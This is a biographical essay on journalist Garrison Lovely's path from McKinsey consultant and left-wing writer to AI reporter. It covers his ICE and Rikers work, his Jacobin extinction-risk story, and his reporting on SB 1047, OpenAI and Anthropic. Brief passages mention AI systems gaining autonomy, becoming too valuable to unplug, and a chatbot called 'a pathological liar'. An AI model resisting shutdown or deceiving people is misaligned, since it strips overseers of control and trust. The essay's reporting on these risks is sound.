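# Garrison Lovely's career: from left-wing writer and podcaster to AI journalist

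## From McKinsey consultant to left-wing writer and podcaster, 2015–2023

Garrison Lovely is a freelance journalist based in Brooklyn, New York, who reports on the politics and economics of artificial intelligence (AI). Before that, he worked at the management consulting firm McKinsey & Company, then spent several years writing for magazines and podcasting on the political left. His first book, about the AI industry, came out in September 2026. Much of the record of his early career comes from his own writing, nearly all of it from after he turned against McKinsey.

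Readers need to know a few terms to follow his work. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary, and the AI company OpenAI's definition refers to "economically valuable work". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend, though some writers also include choosing the right goals.

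AI safety is a field, and a camp in public debate, that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. The AI ethics camp prioritizes AI's present harms, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. In the podcast interview *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?* (Greenberg, 2024), Lovely said that many AI safety people come from EA, though the field is older and larger than EA, while the ethics camp grew out of machine learning and is broadly progressive.

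### Rikers Island and ICE

Lovely joined McKinsey as an intern in the summer of 2015, when he was 21. By then the firm had spent nine months at Rikers Island, New York City's main jail complex, on a contract to reduce violence there. In college, Lovely had co-founded a student group, the Prison Reform and Education Project, and volunteered as a teaching assistant in a prison education program, as he recalled on his podcast, The Most Interesting People I Know (2020).

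The fullest account of the job is Lovely's *Confessions of a McKinsey Whistleblower* (2023), a cover story for the left-wing magazine The Nation. The chance to influence reform at a major jail persuaded him to take the internship. He writes that the work quickly changed how he saw the problem. His team watched surveillance footage of Kalief Browder, whom the city had held at Rikers for three years without trial for allegedly stealing a backpack. In one clip, about ten other incarcerated teenagers beat him. Lovely concluded that beating up the teenagers would be the most efficient way to end the violence, and told his colleagues he was ready to "crack some skulls". A visiting senior partner accused the team of having "gone native". The consultants interviewed dozens of jail staff but, as far as he remembers, no incarcerated people.

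New York City paid McKinsey $27.5 million for its work at Rikers. Guards' use of force rose after 2016, and in 2021 slashings and stabbings were more than 1,000 percent above their 2011 level. Lovely sees this as evidence that McKinsey's work failed, though the figures don't separate its effect from that of other events at the jail. The news organization ProPublica alleged in 2019 that McKinsey had "rigged" its violence-reduction numbers, which McKinsey denied.

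He finished college and started full-time in September 2016, in the Philadelphia office. In January 2017, shortly before Donald Trump took office, McKinsey offered him a project on "talent management" at the headquarters of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. He had one weekend to decide. The team's goals included "Remove people faster", and he told himself that ICE would deport only people with serious criminal records, which was Obama-era policy. Once in office, Trump made nearly all undocumented immigrants targets for deportation and directed ICE to hire 10,000 more deportation officers. That would have nearly tripled their number. Lovely's job was to model how the agency could hire them.

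One February morning, about 15 consultants joined a conference call with Richard Elder, the senior partner who managed the ICE relationship. Elder compared the work to McKinsey's projects on Obamacare, which he said many employees had objected to but carried out anyway. "The firm does execution, not policy," he told them. Lovely asked what, then, would have stopped McKinsey from helping the Nazis more efficiently buy barbed wire for their concentration camps. He recalls Elder muttering something about a values-based organization. Elder did not respond to Lovely's later requests for comment.

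Lovely stayed on the project. He considered leaking to a newspaper but decided that nothing he had would stand out among the scandals of those weeks. He also reasoned that his replacement would probably object less than he did. So he pressed ICE to spread the hiring over as many years as it could and to leave attrition out of its targets, which would have kept them lower. Trump never got the money for the expansion, so it is hard to say whether this mattered. Lovely worked on three more projects, all in the private sector, before the firm advised him to give notice after about a year and a half there.

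### The anonymous essay

In 2018 Current Affairs, a left-wing print magazine based in New Orleans, included McKinsey in a list of topics on which it wanted pitches, and Lovely pitched an article. The magazine published it without his name in 2019 because he was afraid to attack such a powerful institution in public, as he explained in *Has McKinsey Tried To Kill Me Yet?*, a post in Obsolete, the newsletter he later started.

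*McKinsey & Company*, published in Current Affairs with the subtitle "Capital's Willing Executioners", contains some memoir but is mostly an argument about the firm's structure. McKinsey's consultants gave 27 times as much money to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign as to Trump's, and members of Lovely's own team attended the Women's March while they served an agency under Trump's direction. Lovely attributes their willingness to do such work to the way McKinsey governs itself. It is a partnership whose managing director has surprisingly little control over whom the partners serve, and the firm will generally do the work if a partner can staff a team. Letting consultants decline clients they dislike removes a safeguard in practice, because the objectors go to other projects and the client needs only the small minority who are willing.

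Lovely then disputes the claim that the firm stays out of policy. He argues that a president sets an agency's direction, so anyone who helps carry it out is taking part in politics. The consultants also promote the option they favor by putting it first, with the best evidence behind it. Their slides carry the client's logo and almost never McKinsey's, so that a leaked deck would not lead back to the firm. This lets McKinsey share in its clients' successes and escape their failures. His example is Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Enron's accountants, Arthur Andersen, collapsed too, but McKinsey survived, even though he writes that it had been just as close to the key decision-makers.

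The essay also describes reforms that such a firm cannot recommend. At a jail he does not name, Lovely raised cash bail, prosecutors' discretion and the war on drugs, arguing that jails are violent mainly because they hold so many people. His superiors told him these were "out of scope". He later wrote in the Nation story that ending cash bail would have cut the flow of people through Rikers by roughly 45,000, well over half.

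Lovely's larger claims are less well supported. He calls McKinsey a "catalyst and accelerant to every trend in the world economy", from runaway executive pay to privatization, but has little evidence on how much of this would have happened without the firm. He concedes that some companies would not have survived without mass layoffs, and that others share responsibility for the outcomes he deplores. He also discusses the excuses consultants make to themselves, including that someone will do the job anyway and that they will do more good than their likely replacement. He had stayed at ICE for nearly the same reason, though he doesn't mention this in the essay.

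Lovely had enjoyed writing before the essay but hadn't planned to make a living from it. He says in the Obsolete post that the joy of writing it and its warm reception made him change his whole career plan. He still kept his name off it for more than four years because he was ashamed of the work and feared that McKinsey would sue or smear him. He also had a practical reason, since a McKinsey alumnus had co-founded the nonprofit where he worked next and three others were among its advisers and board members. He was less cautious about protesting ICE. In June 2019, police arrested him and 35 others for blocking traffic outside an ICE detention facility in New Jersey during a protest organized by the advocacy group Never Again Action.

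Lovely first went public as a source for Walt Bogdanich and Michael Forsythe's book *When McKinsey Comes to Town* (Doubleday, 2022). He also gave CBS News an interview when the book came out. *Suckers for Ideals*, a review of the book (Stice, 2023), described both McKinsey's influence and its "catalog of harm" as hidden.

### "Execution, not policy"

The Nation published his signed story on September 5, 2023. This time he named the agency, the jail and the partner, and acknowledged writing the 2019 essay. Luke Savage confirmed Lovely's authorship the following month in his introduction to *McKinsey Is Ultraprestigious. It's Also a Blight on the World*, an interview with Lovely in the socialist magazine Jacobin.

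If a firm only executes, as the sentence from the conference call had it, then the client makes every decision about ends and the firm is responsible only for the quality of its work. Lovely objects that whoever draws up a plan to hire 10,000 deportation officers shares responsibility for the deportations, because the plan has no other use. McKinsey's written values in his time covered duties to clients and colleagues but not the firm's effect on the world. He could point to no violation of them at ICE, he writes, "because there weren't any". The promise that nobody has to serve a client they disagree with "pushes ethical responsibility downward onto each individual", and the secrecy about clients means that the individual doesn't have to explain the choice to anyone. Lovely never had to tell people that he worked for ICE, because the rules forbade it.

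Elder's comparison with Obamacare has some force. People on the left would presumably not want consultants who dislike public health insurance to obstruct it, and civil servants often carry out policies they oppose. But Lovely's argument doesn't require everyone who executes a policy to share fully in the blame for it. McKinsey chooses its clients, so "We only execute" doesn't justify its decision to take the job. Lovely had also pointed out in 2019 that McKinsey can afford to turn down lucrative work that other firms cannot.

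McKinsey disputed parts of the record. A spokesperson told Lovely that many offices hold a "Values Day" each year and that an "obligation to dissent" had long been a core value of the firm. ProPublica and The New York Times had reported that McKinsey helped ICE increase arrests and speed up deportations after Lovely left the project, and that some of its advice was so extreme that it made ICE staff uncomfortable. McKinsey called the reporting false, but ProPublica said the firm offered almost no evidence for this.

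The account of the call comes from Lovely alone, and he acknowledges that McKinsey's secrecy left some details dependent on his own recollection. The "execution, not policy" line appears in the 2019 essay, about two years after the event, and he told the story again to Greenberg in 2024. The 2019 version does not include the question about barbed wire. Instead, it has Lovely's own comparison with the production of Zyklon B, the poison gas used in the Nazi death camps.

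Lovely proposed that governments investigate McKinsey, and that universities either ban it from recruiting on campus or give candidates a dossier on its conduct. The conservative magazine National Review (2023) replied within the month and agreed with much of this, including his hope for "a full de-McKinsey-fication of society", but objected to his politics. It argued that Lovely treats elite universities as victims even though they produce the amoral strivers McKinsey hires. It also argued that McKinsey is a poor emblem of capitalism because it sells minor efficiencies, and that the firm's promotion of diversity programs and socially minded investing shows the left is closer to the status quo than he admits. Finally, it maintained that every functioning state needs something like ICE, and criticized him for not mentioning China, where McKinsey had advised at least 22 of the 100 biggest state-owned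 companies.

The point about China is fair, since neither of Lovely's pieces discusses McKinsey's work there. But it depends on his main premise, because McKinsey is to blame for what its Chinese clients do only if carrying out a client's plans makes the firm partly responsible for them. The disagreement over ICE is about whether the policy was bad, which doesn't affect the "execution" defense. (The reply also mistakenly places the barbed-wire exchange at Rikers; it took place on the ICE call.) Lovely answered in a Twitter thread, which his Obsolete post mentions without repeating its arguments.

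### Other magazine work

Lovely wrote about several subjects besides McKinsey, and for some years he had no specialism. In April 2019 he published *Make America Trip Again*, an article on psychedelic drugs and his second piece for Current Affairs, the magazine that had launched him. Most of it recounts the drugs' early promise in psychiatry, the CIA's secret funding of LSD research, and then prohibition. The most distinctive section is about economics. Magic mushrooms grow wild, so nobody can patent them, and a treatment that may work in a single session is a poor product for a company that relies on repeat prescriptions. Johnson & Johnson had got around the patent problem with ketamine, an old anesthetic, by patenting a nasal spray. Lovely was hopeful about the medical results but warned that many came from small samples and highly motivated researchers. He was also hopeful about the politics.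 In *Return trip*, on the radio show This Is Hell!, he suggested that the sense of connection people feel on psychedelics might help with problems like climate change. He didn't know if it was "the silver bullet", he said, "but it certainly can't hurt."

Lovely interviewed musicians for Jacobin, beginning a series with Conor Oberst of Bright Eyes in the fall of 2020 and later speaking to Michael Stipe, the former singer of R.E.M. *R.E.M.'s Michael Stipe Talks to Jacobin* (Lovely, 2021) covers Stipe's upbringing, music and politics; Stipe had once introduced Bernie Sanders at a rally. Lovely also wrote about fish welfare for Vox and the study of progress for BBC Future, topics more closely associated with effective altruism than with the socialist press.

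### The podcast

Lovely pursued that second interest on his podcast, which he launched on May 23, 2019. His first guest was Chloe Cockburn, who ran grant-making against mass incarceration at Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in EA. According to the feed of *The Most Interesting People I Know* (2024), the show covers science, ethics and politics and favors guests from EA and the left. Episodes feature one guest for an hour or more and come with a long reading list. The show was never neutral. Two weeks after the first episode, Lovely released it again with an endorsement of Tiffany Cabán, a public defender running for Queens district attorney.

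His guests from the left included Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs; Meagan Day, a Jacobin writer who made the case for Sanders in January 2020; and Alexander Zaitchik, a journalist who argued that Bill Gates had impeded global access to Covid vaccines. His guests from EA included Marcus Davis of the research group Rethink Priorities and Charlie Bresler, whose nonprofit promotes giving to the global poor. Lovely liked to put one side's questions to the other. He presented an effective altruist's challenge to Edgar Villanueva, who wrote *Decolonizing Wealth*, and asked Bresler why effective altruists weren't more radical. When he announced the show on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's discussion site, Lovely admitted that he tended to treat any exchange of ideas as an argument to win, which he attributed partly to years of competitive debate. He credited an early guest,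 Spencer Greenberg, with showing him another way to talk.

Lovely had reached episode 25 by August 2020, fifteen months after the show began, but the next ten episodes took almost four more years. No episodes came out between May 2021 and October 2022, and two more gaps of about nine months each followed. The last episode in the feed, from May 2024, features the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

On October 26, 2022, Lovely released the episode that bears most directly on his own position, with Habiba Islam, a leftist and a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, an organization that grew out of EA and helps people find high-impact work. In his notes to the episode on The Most Interesting People I Know (2024), he recalled that when he first got into EA and left politics he had "grand plans to try to reconcile the two". He thought EA could teach the left to set priorities, respond to evidence and do whatever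 works. He also thought EA had major blind spots in areas the left knew something about, including history and how to build movements, shape narratives and analyze power. By 2022 time had "tempered my ambitions a bit". He still believed each side had a lot to learn, but now thought there were good reasons for them to remain distinct.

Lovely's pitch to effective altruists was more upbeat. In *The left and effective altruism with Habiba Islam*, a post on their forum, he said that he had been active in both communities for about five years and that EA was almost certainly missing good people because it lacked the right arguments and framing. He attributed some of the distance between the two communities to bad-faith criticism and honest misunderstanding, but said he didn't think all leftists would come around.

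He explained the conflicts between effective altruism (EA) and the left most fully to Greenberg in 2024. He finds the two compatible in principle, since both reject the idea that a stranger abroad counts for less than a neighbor, but he sees three conflicts in practice. Opposition to capitalism is "almost an axiom" for leftists, whereas effective altruists are supposed to start with no commitment beyond doing the most good, and may well conclude that markets have done a great deal of good. EA has also relied on billionaires' money, which revolts the left. And EA tends to look for technical fixes and quiet influence on people in power, while the left looks to mass politics, though he noted exceptions, such as the animal advocates who organize protests. The first conflict seems the hardest to resolve, because funding and tactics can change, but the two movements will keep choosing different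 work if the left starts out opposed to capitalism and EA leaves the question open.

Lovely recorded the Islam episode before the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among EA's largest donors. In the episode, Islam cited Bankman-Fried as an example of someone doing good. Lovely later added a note that, "to say the least", she no longer endorsed this. Lovely also had a tie to EA philanthropy through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on their giving. On August 6, 2023, he told listeners that he used to work there as a media consultant, while introducing an episode on nuclear weapons with Longview's Carl Robichaud. He gave no dates for the job, so it is unclear whether it overlapped with the Islam episode.

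## The turn to AI and the Jacobin cover story, 2023–2024

Lovely turned to AI in the second half of 2023, when he began work on a cover story for Jacobin's winter issue. He spent five months on it and, in his Obsolete newsletter post *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, called it the most ambitious story of his career. In May 2024 he told listeners of The Most Interesting People I Know that he had "started focusing my journalism on the topic".

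After Lovely came across effective altruism (EA) in 2017, he gave 10 to 20 percent of his income to charities working on global health and against factory farming. He had known for years that some people in EA feared AI could wipe out humanity, but he writes that he viewed them "with some wariness", because the problem was so uncertain and so much avoidable suffering was already happening.

Lovely explained his interest in AI to Greenberg in the interview released in June 2024. He said AI was already a big deal and would become a bigger one, and that the release of ChatGPT had made society take it seriously. Yet the left, he said, paid it little attention, even though "unelected capitalists" were trying to build machines that would replace human labor. Some leftists doubted that the technology would work. Lovely thought taste also played a part, since people who care a lot about technology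 are often hostile to the left, and leftists tend to lump anyone worried about AI in with them.

### Three sides

Lovely's *Jacobin* cover story, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, came out in January 2024. It is about 9,000 words long and draws on conversations with more than three dozen people. It opens with two men who seem unconcerned about human extinction. Google's cofounder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent it "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told Lovely that consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, told Lovely that what such people want should be a crime.

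Lovely divides the debate into three camps. Bengio and his fellow laureate Geoffrey Hinton joined the AI safety camp in 2023, and that May they were the lead signatories of a one-sentence letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People in the AI ethics camp, such as the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, expect more discrimination in prison and loan decisions, harsher workplaces and a richer tech elite. The third camp, the boosters, thinks AI is moving too slowly. Its best-known member is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who has written that preventable deaths caused by slowing AI down are "a form of murder".

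Lovely never says that extinction is likely. He cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine learning researchers put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 10 percent or more. He also cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who told him that even a 5 percent chance of human-level AI would be worth worrying about. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because many respondents may have given the question little thought. Bengio guessed in the same story that only about 5 percent of researchers in the field paid attention to it.

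Lovely's case to the left is mostly political. He argues that legislators were alarmed by AI and would listen to "certain techies" if those techies admitted how capable it was becoming. Socialists who refused to discuss future systems were, he says, "ceding their seat at the table". For readers who think extinction is science fiction, he also argues that whoever builds AGI will have to decide what goals it should have, which he compares to writing a constitution for a new country. For now, private companies were making that decision. This seems to me the stronger argument because it doesn't require an estimate of the chance of doom.

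### A labor force of billions

Lovely writes that a compliant AGI would be "the worker capitalists can only dream of", tireless and with no need for bathroom breaks. He connects this to the extinction argument. He imagines a future model, GPT-7, that could do most of a human worker's tasks, with a day's worth costing a few dollars. Each copy would be wildly profitable, so its owners would keep using the profits to run more. There could eventually be billions of digital workers, each worth much more than the energy it uses. Some could do AI research and perhaps design systems far more capable than people. Lovely adds that some safety advocates think the number of digital workers alone could threaten humanity, even without superintelligence.

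The most questionable step is from one profitable copy to billions. The first copy earns so much because it competes with people who expect human wages. A billion copies offering the same work would drive its price down, and they would need chips, data centers and power stations, which take years to build. If the copies can do most of a job's tasks but still need a person for the rest, the supply of people also limits how many copies are useful. So the number of copies might grow very large, but more slowly than "explosion" implies, and it's doubtful that each would stay so profitable. Human workers have little reason to be reassured, because their pay would fall with the price of the work.

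A huge digital workforce would kill people only if the systems pursued goals that conflict with ours or someone misused them. Several skeptics, including the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, told Lovely that they had seen no convincing evidence of AI becoming more autonomous. He replied that companies were working hard to make it more autonomous, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the business value of more powerful agents. Lovely also doubts that people could just unplug a dangerous system, because he thinks it would probably be the most valuable thing in existence by then and might be harder to unplug than the New York Stock Exchange.

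### "Capitalism makes it worse"

Lovely thinks competition makes the danger hard to manage. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and rushed out its own chatbot, Bard, although employees had called it "a pathological liar". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said he didn't think developers' intentions particularly mattered under such pressure. Companies invested more than $600 billion in AI between 2020 and 2022, but there were only 400 full-time safety researchers, according to one estimate from September 2022.

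Lovely's longest example is OpenAI, whose nonprofit board had a legal duty to humanity rather than to investors. The board fired Altman on November 17, 2023. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered jobs to the whole staff. Most of them threatened to accept, and Altman was back within a week. Lovely reports that the board acted mainly because it mistrusted Altman, although early rumors blamed a dispute over safety. The episode therefore suggests that the board could not use its formal power against the company's investors and staff, but it is poor evidence that profit defeated caution on a particular decision.

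He gave Greenberg a more general version of the argument. He said that more capable and more independent models tend to make more money, while effort spent on safety could have gone into releasing a product faster, so profit-seeking firms will put too little effort into safety. He allowed for exceptions, since a very capable model may cost too much to run and customers don't want a chatbot that spouts racism. He also suggested that because a corporation can't lose more than everything it has, bankruptcy and human extinction are much the same to it financially. He called this "a fun little idea" and granted that a company's chief executive, board and shareholders would obviously see the difference.

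It is less clear how much of the race is due to capitalism. Chalmers told Lovely that a socialist world would also have strong incentives to build AGI. Lovely conceded that this might be true, but thinks firms have a stronger incentive because labor is one of their biggest costs, while governments also have to worry about stability and mass unemployment. One developer at a leading lab had told him that the labs' leaders want profit mainly as a way to raise funds. Other people in the article want glory, or to live forever. The evidence supports Lovely's heading for this part of the article, "Capitalism Makes It Worse", but doesn't quite support his last line, "it's capitalism versus humanity".

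That line comes after a description of trillion-dollar companies in one corner and civil society groups in the other. The groups have closer ties to the industry than this description suggests. Open Philanthropy, the leading funder of AI safety organizations, gets its money from a cofounder of Facebook and once granted OpenAI $30 million. Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Lovely reports all of this himself. He also discloses that he had received a one-time grant from EA Funds, which Open Philanthropy helps finance, to support publishing work at the news nonprofit New York Focus.

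### Safety against ethics

AI ethics researchers whom Lovely interviewed for the story objected sharply to the extinction argument. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described talk of existential risk as "a play to take all the air out of the room" and so prevent action on present harms. Ajeya Cotra, who researched AI risk at Open Philanthropy, replied that it is "a very anti-industry belief to have", since a company whose product might kill everyone ought to face very strict laws. Lovely found that most of the nearly 700 people who signed the extinction letter were academics, and that none were from Amazon, Apple or IBM and none were Meta executives. But the heads of the top AI labs did sign, including the head of a lab owned by Google, so the list shows only that most of Big Tech stayed away.

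Raji made the subtler point that tech giants, if they have to be the villain, would rather the harm be "abstract and long-term in timeline". Lovely found this far more plausible than the idea that companies were deliberately promoting fears of apocalypse as advertising. Raji also said that the safety camp has "way more money and power" than the ethics camp. One estimate put 2022 funding for AI safety at $144 million, and Lovely could find no equivalent figure for ethics. He responded that industry dwarfs both camps, with about $94 million spent on AI lobbying in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 alone.

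There were also personal grievances. In 2020, Google forced out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. When CNN asked Hinton why he had not supported her, he said her concerns weren't "as existentially serious" as his own.

Lovely interviewed Bengio while reporting the story and released the recording on May 9, 2024, as an episode of his podcast, The Most Interesting People I Know. His episode notes present Bengio as a counterexample to the feud between AI ethics and AI safety, a scientist who worked for years on AI's immediate harms and also fears extinction. Bengio calls the choice between ethics and safety a false one. The two also discussed how AI concentrates power and why good regulation would help with many kinds of risk at once.

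Lovely holds both views, which shows that they are compatible. It is less clear whether the two camps can avoid competing for money and attention, and Lovely acknowledged the problem to Greenberg. If you think there is even a 1 percent chance that AI ends the world within 50 years, he said, that "swamps any other problem with AI", and safety people do put their own cause first in practice. He saw the best hope in specific policies. Both camps had called for protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and for making developers liable for harm. They disagreed more about government licenses for large models, which some ethics researchers expected to entrench the biggest firms, and about whether to let anyone download powerful models.

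### Early reception

Lovely says on his newsletter's introductory page that the cover story "made rounds" among staff of several US senators and representatives, whom he doesn't name. A Marxist archive posted a Swedish translation of his text, and the left-wing radio show This Is Hell! interviewed him about it. In the episode, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, he said that an AGI able to replace most labor would mean fewer jobs and more production, leaving a political fight over who gets the surplus. OpenAI had promised to give its nonprofit everything above a hundredfold return to investors, but nothing would force it to share that money with the world.

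He also posted the story on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, as *My cover story in Jacobin on AI capitalism and the x-risk*. One commenter called it by far the strongest case aimed at leftists they had seen, and hoped the frequent mentions of effective altruism wouldn't put those readers off.

### SB 1047

A California bill soon tested Lovely's claim that industry was the common opponent. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and used more computing power than any known model. Their developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut the model down. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wiener said he was trying to write into law the safeguards that industry leaders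 had themselves called for.

On August 15, 2024, The Nation published Lovely's *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*. *My article in The Nation*, his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he spoke to more than a dozen sources. AI executives had said for years that they wanted regulation and that their products might end the world. But when a legislature was about to regulate them, none of the major companies supported the bill. Google and Meta opposed it outright. OpenAI said that the federal government should handle such risks, but Lovely pointed out that Republicans had promised to block meaningful federal legislation.

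The best argument against the bill was that nobody yet knew which precautions work. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". If so, a state that penalizes companies for skipping certain measures might lock in the wrong ones. Anthropic proposed letting each developer write its own safety plan and holding it liable if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Lovely answered that the companies wanted to wait and see on regulation while they raced ahead with the technology. He was right about the inconsistency, but neither that nor his details about Lofgren's donations from tech companies and her daughter's job at Google show whether the law would have chosen good precautions.

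His harshest charge was that partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had "brazenly lied" about the bill. They said developers would have to certify that their models could never cause harm, but under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) likewise found that critics had misdescribed the shutdown rule and which developers the bill covered. The critics had some excuse on the shutdown rule, though, because its earlier wording must have left room for doubt. They warned that the rule would destroy open-source AI, and Wiener amended the bill to make clear that it wouldn't apply to models outside a developer's control.

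More amendments to the bill appeared on the day the article was published, and Lovely described them in Obsolete's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. They lowered the standard to "reasonable care", removed a planned new agency, and let the attorney general seek civil penalties only after a catastrophe or when one was imminent. Anthropic got most of what it had asked for. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the AI critic Marcus borrowed Lovely's phrase "mask-off" but complained that the bill could now do little until something terrible had happened.

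Lovely did not expect any major company besides Anthropic to support even the weaker version. Anthropic and xAI both backed it, according to *SB 1047*, an October 2024 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed, but the industry was less united than the phrase "mask-off moment" suggests.

People in film and television also supported the bill. Lovely covered this for The Verge on September 24, 2024, in *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*. More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had joined the campaign. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, wrote that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI, and warned that the safety movement could end up as "just another generic left-wing cause". He suggested splitting the bill into smaller parts on which both sides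 might agree, such as audits and whistleblower protections.

The legislature passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 in the Assembly and 29 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He said a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. In his Jacobin article *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, Lovely asked whether the state should then regulate neither, and he blamed the veto on a pressure campaign by the tech industry. The industry did run such a campaign, but Lovely and Alexander were both inferring Newsom's motives when they concluded that it decided the matter. In a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25.

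Lovely's work also interested Alexander because he had assumed that socialists would never ally with people worried about existential risk, and he was surprised by how fairly socialist magazines covered the bill. His example was the "capitalism versus humanity" passage, which originally ended the cover story and which Lovely seems to have reused in the veto article. Alexander warned against reading too much into this example, since Lovely was himself an effective altruist, "one of our few really committed socialists", with whom he had clashed before. Still, he thought Jacobin's willingness to publish Lovely suggested "a broader sea change within the socialist movement". In a later post, quoted on the archive page *Garrison Lovely*, he called Lovely's work "some of the better SB 1047 coverage".

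Alexander's other example of the change was Current Affairs. Its editor, Nathan Robinson, had written that he once thought most claims about AI were hype but no longer did. Robinson also interviewed Lovely for the magazine's *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?* Lovely, who had by then written about AI safety for The New York Times, argued in the interview that company self-regulation was not enough. But two magazines are a small sample, and Lovely had written for both long before he took up AI. A later Transformer article, *The left is missing out on AI*, still found that the left had "largely refused to engage seriously with AI".

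## The Obsolete newsletter, the Omidyar residency and outside funding, 2023–2026

By the time Lovely covered SB 1047, he had his own publication on Substack, which by his account he started after August 2023. The earliest post from it that he shared on LessWrong, where he writes as garrison, dates from February 10, 2024. In its title, he claimed that Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety strategy. The publication was called Obsolete by December 2024, when Omidyar Network (2024), a philanthropic organization concerned with technology and society, mentioned "The Obsolete Newsletter" while announcing a residency for him.

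Obsolete is named for what humanity might become. Lovely writes on the newsletter's About page that some of the most powerful and best-funded organizations in history are trying to build systems that would make humans obsolete. He thinks it's "far from clear that they will succeed", but says the companies and their leaders need critical scrutiny either way.

In November 2025 Lovely described the newsletter's subject as "the intersection of capitalism, geopolitics, and artificial intelligence". A year later the About page gave it as "the political economy of artificial intelligence". Political economy is the study of how wealth and political power shape each other, so the new phrase covers much of the same ground but no longer mentions geopolitics separately. This fits what he was publishing. In November 2024 he accused China hawks of manufacturing an AI arms race, but most of his later posts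 are about American companies.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

Lovely covered OpenAI's restructuring from February to October 2025. The company planned to end its nonprofit board's control and leave the nonprofit as a very rich charity. *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots*, published in Obsolete on April 17, is his fullest account of the case against the plan.

Much of the public argument was about what the nonprofit should be paid. Elon Musk, who was suing to stop the conversion, had offered $97.4 billion for its assets. An unnamed former employee told Lovely this was the wrong question, comparing it to asking how much a nonprofit created to make nuclear technology benefit humanity should have accepted in 1943 to give up control of the Manhattan Project. Michael Dorff of UCLA Law agreed that no amount of money would let OpenAI's nonprofit pursue its mission better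 than control did. His colleague Rose Chan Loui said the plan changed the nonprofit's purpose, and OpenAI would have to persuade a court that it had grounds to do so.

OpenAI listed ten "independent" members of the nonprofit's board, including Altman. Using securities filings, news reports and a business database, Lovely found that at least seven of them, or their spouses, had significant investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. Chan Loui explained that in 2019 OpenAI had counted directors as independent if they held no equity in OpenAI, whereas the law also considers interests in its suppliers and customers. These investments don't prove that any director acted badly, and the chair, Bret Taylor, had promised to recuse himself where he had a conflict. But the directors would decide what the nonprofit got for giving up control. Lovely also noticed that a state bill introduced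 in February, which would have blocked the conversion, had been changed without explanation by April into a bill about aircraft liens.

OpenAI did not answer his requests for comment, so the story contains almost no defense of the plan. On May 5 the company reversed course and said that the nonprofit would stay in control (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). Many opponents took this as a victory, but Lovely pointed out in Obsolete the same day that the caps on investors' profits might still disappear. Twelve days later he reported on an unpublished letter in which OpenAI defended its revised plan and attacked its critics. According to his headline, the company "admitted" in the letter that the nonprofit board would soon have much less power.

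The attorneys general of Delaware and California approved OpenAI's restructuring, with conditions, on October 28. Lovely reported in *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* (2025) that the profit caps were gone. On Bluesky, he called the deal "a tensely negotiated settlement". The nonprofit kept formal control and received a stake of about 26 percent in the company, then worth some $130 billion.

His headline was too strong if the "nonprofit era" means the nonprofit's control, but he was right to watch the caps on investors' returns, since the nonprofit was to get everything above them. A fixed share is better for the nonprofit if OpenAI does only fairly well, because investors might never have reached the caps. It is much worse if OpenAI builds AGI and earns the enormous sums the caps were designed for.

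### Anthropic's promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, assigns models to AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and requires stronger safeguards at each higher level. The company did not yet know what the higher levels should involve, so it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". On May 22, 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. The same day, Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the latest version of the policy, then eight days old, did not define ASL-4.

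An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Lovely asked what a commitment was worth if the company could change it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson objected that the board must approve changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Lovely wrote in the article that the trust had problems too, since it was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, but Anthropic's website listed only four directors in all. He got no answer about this before publication.

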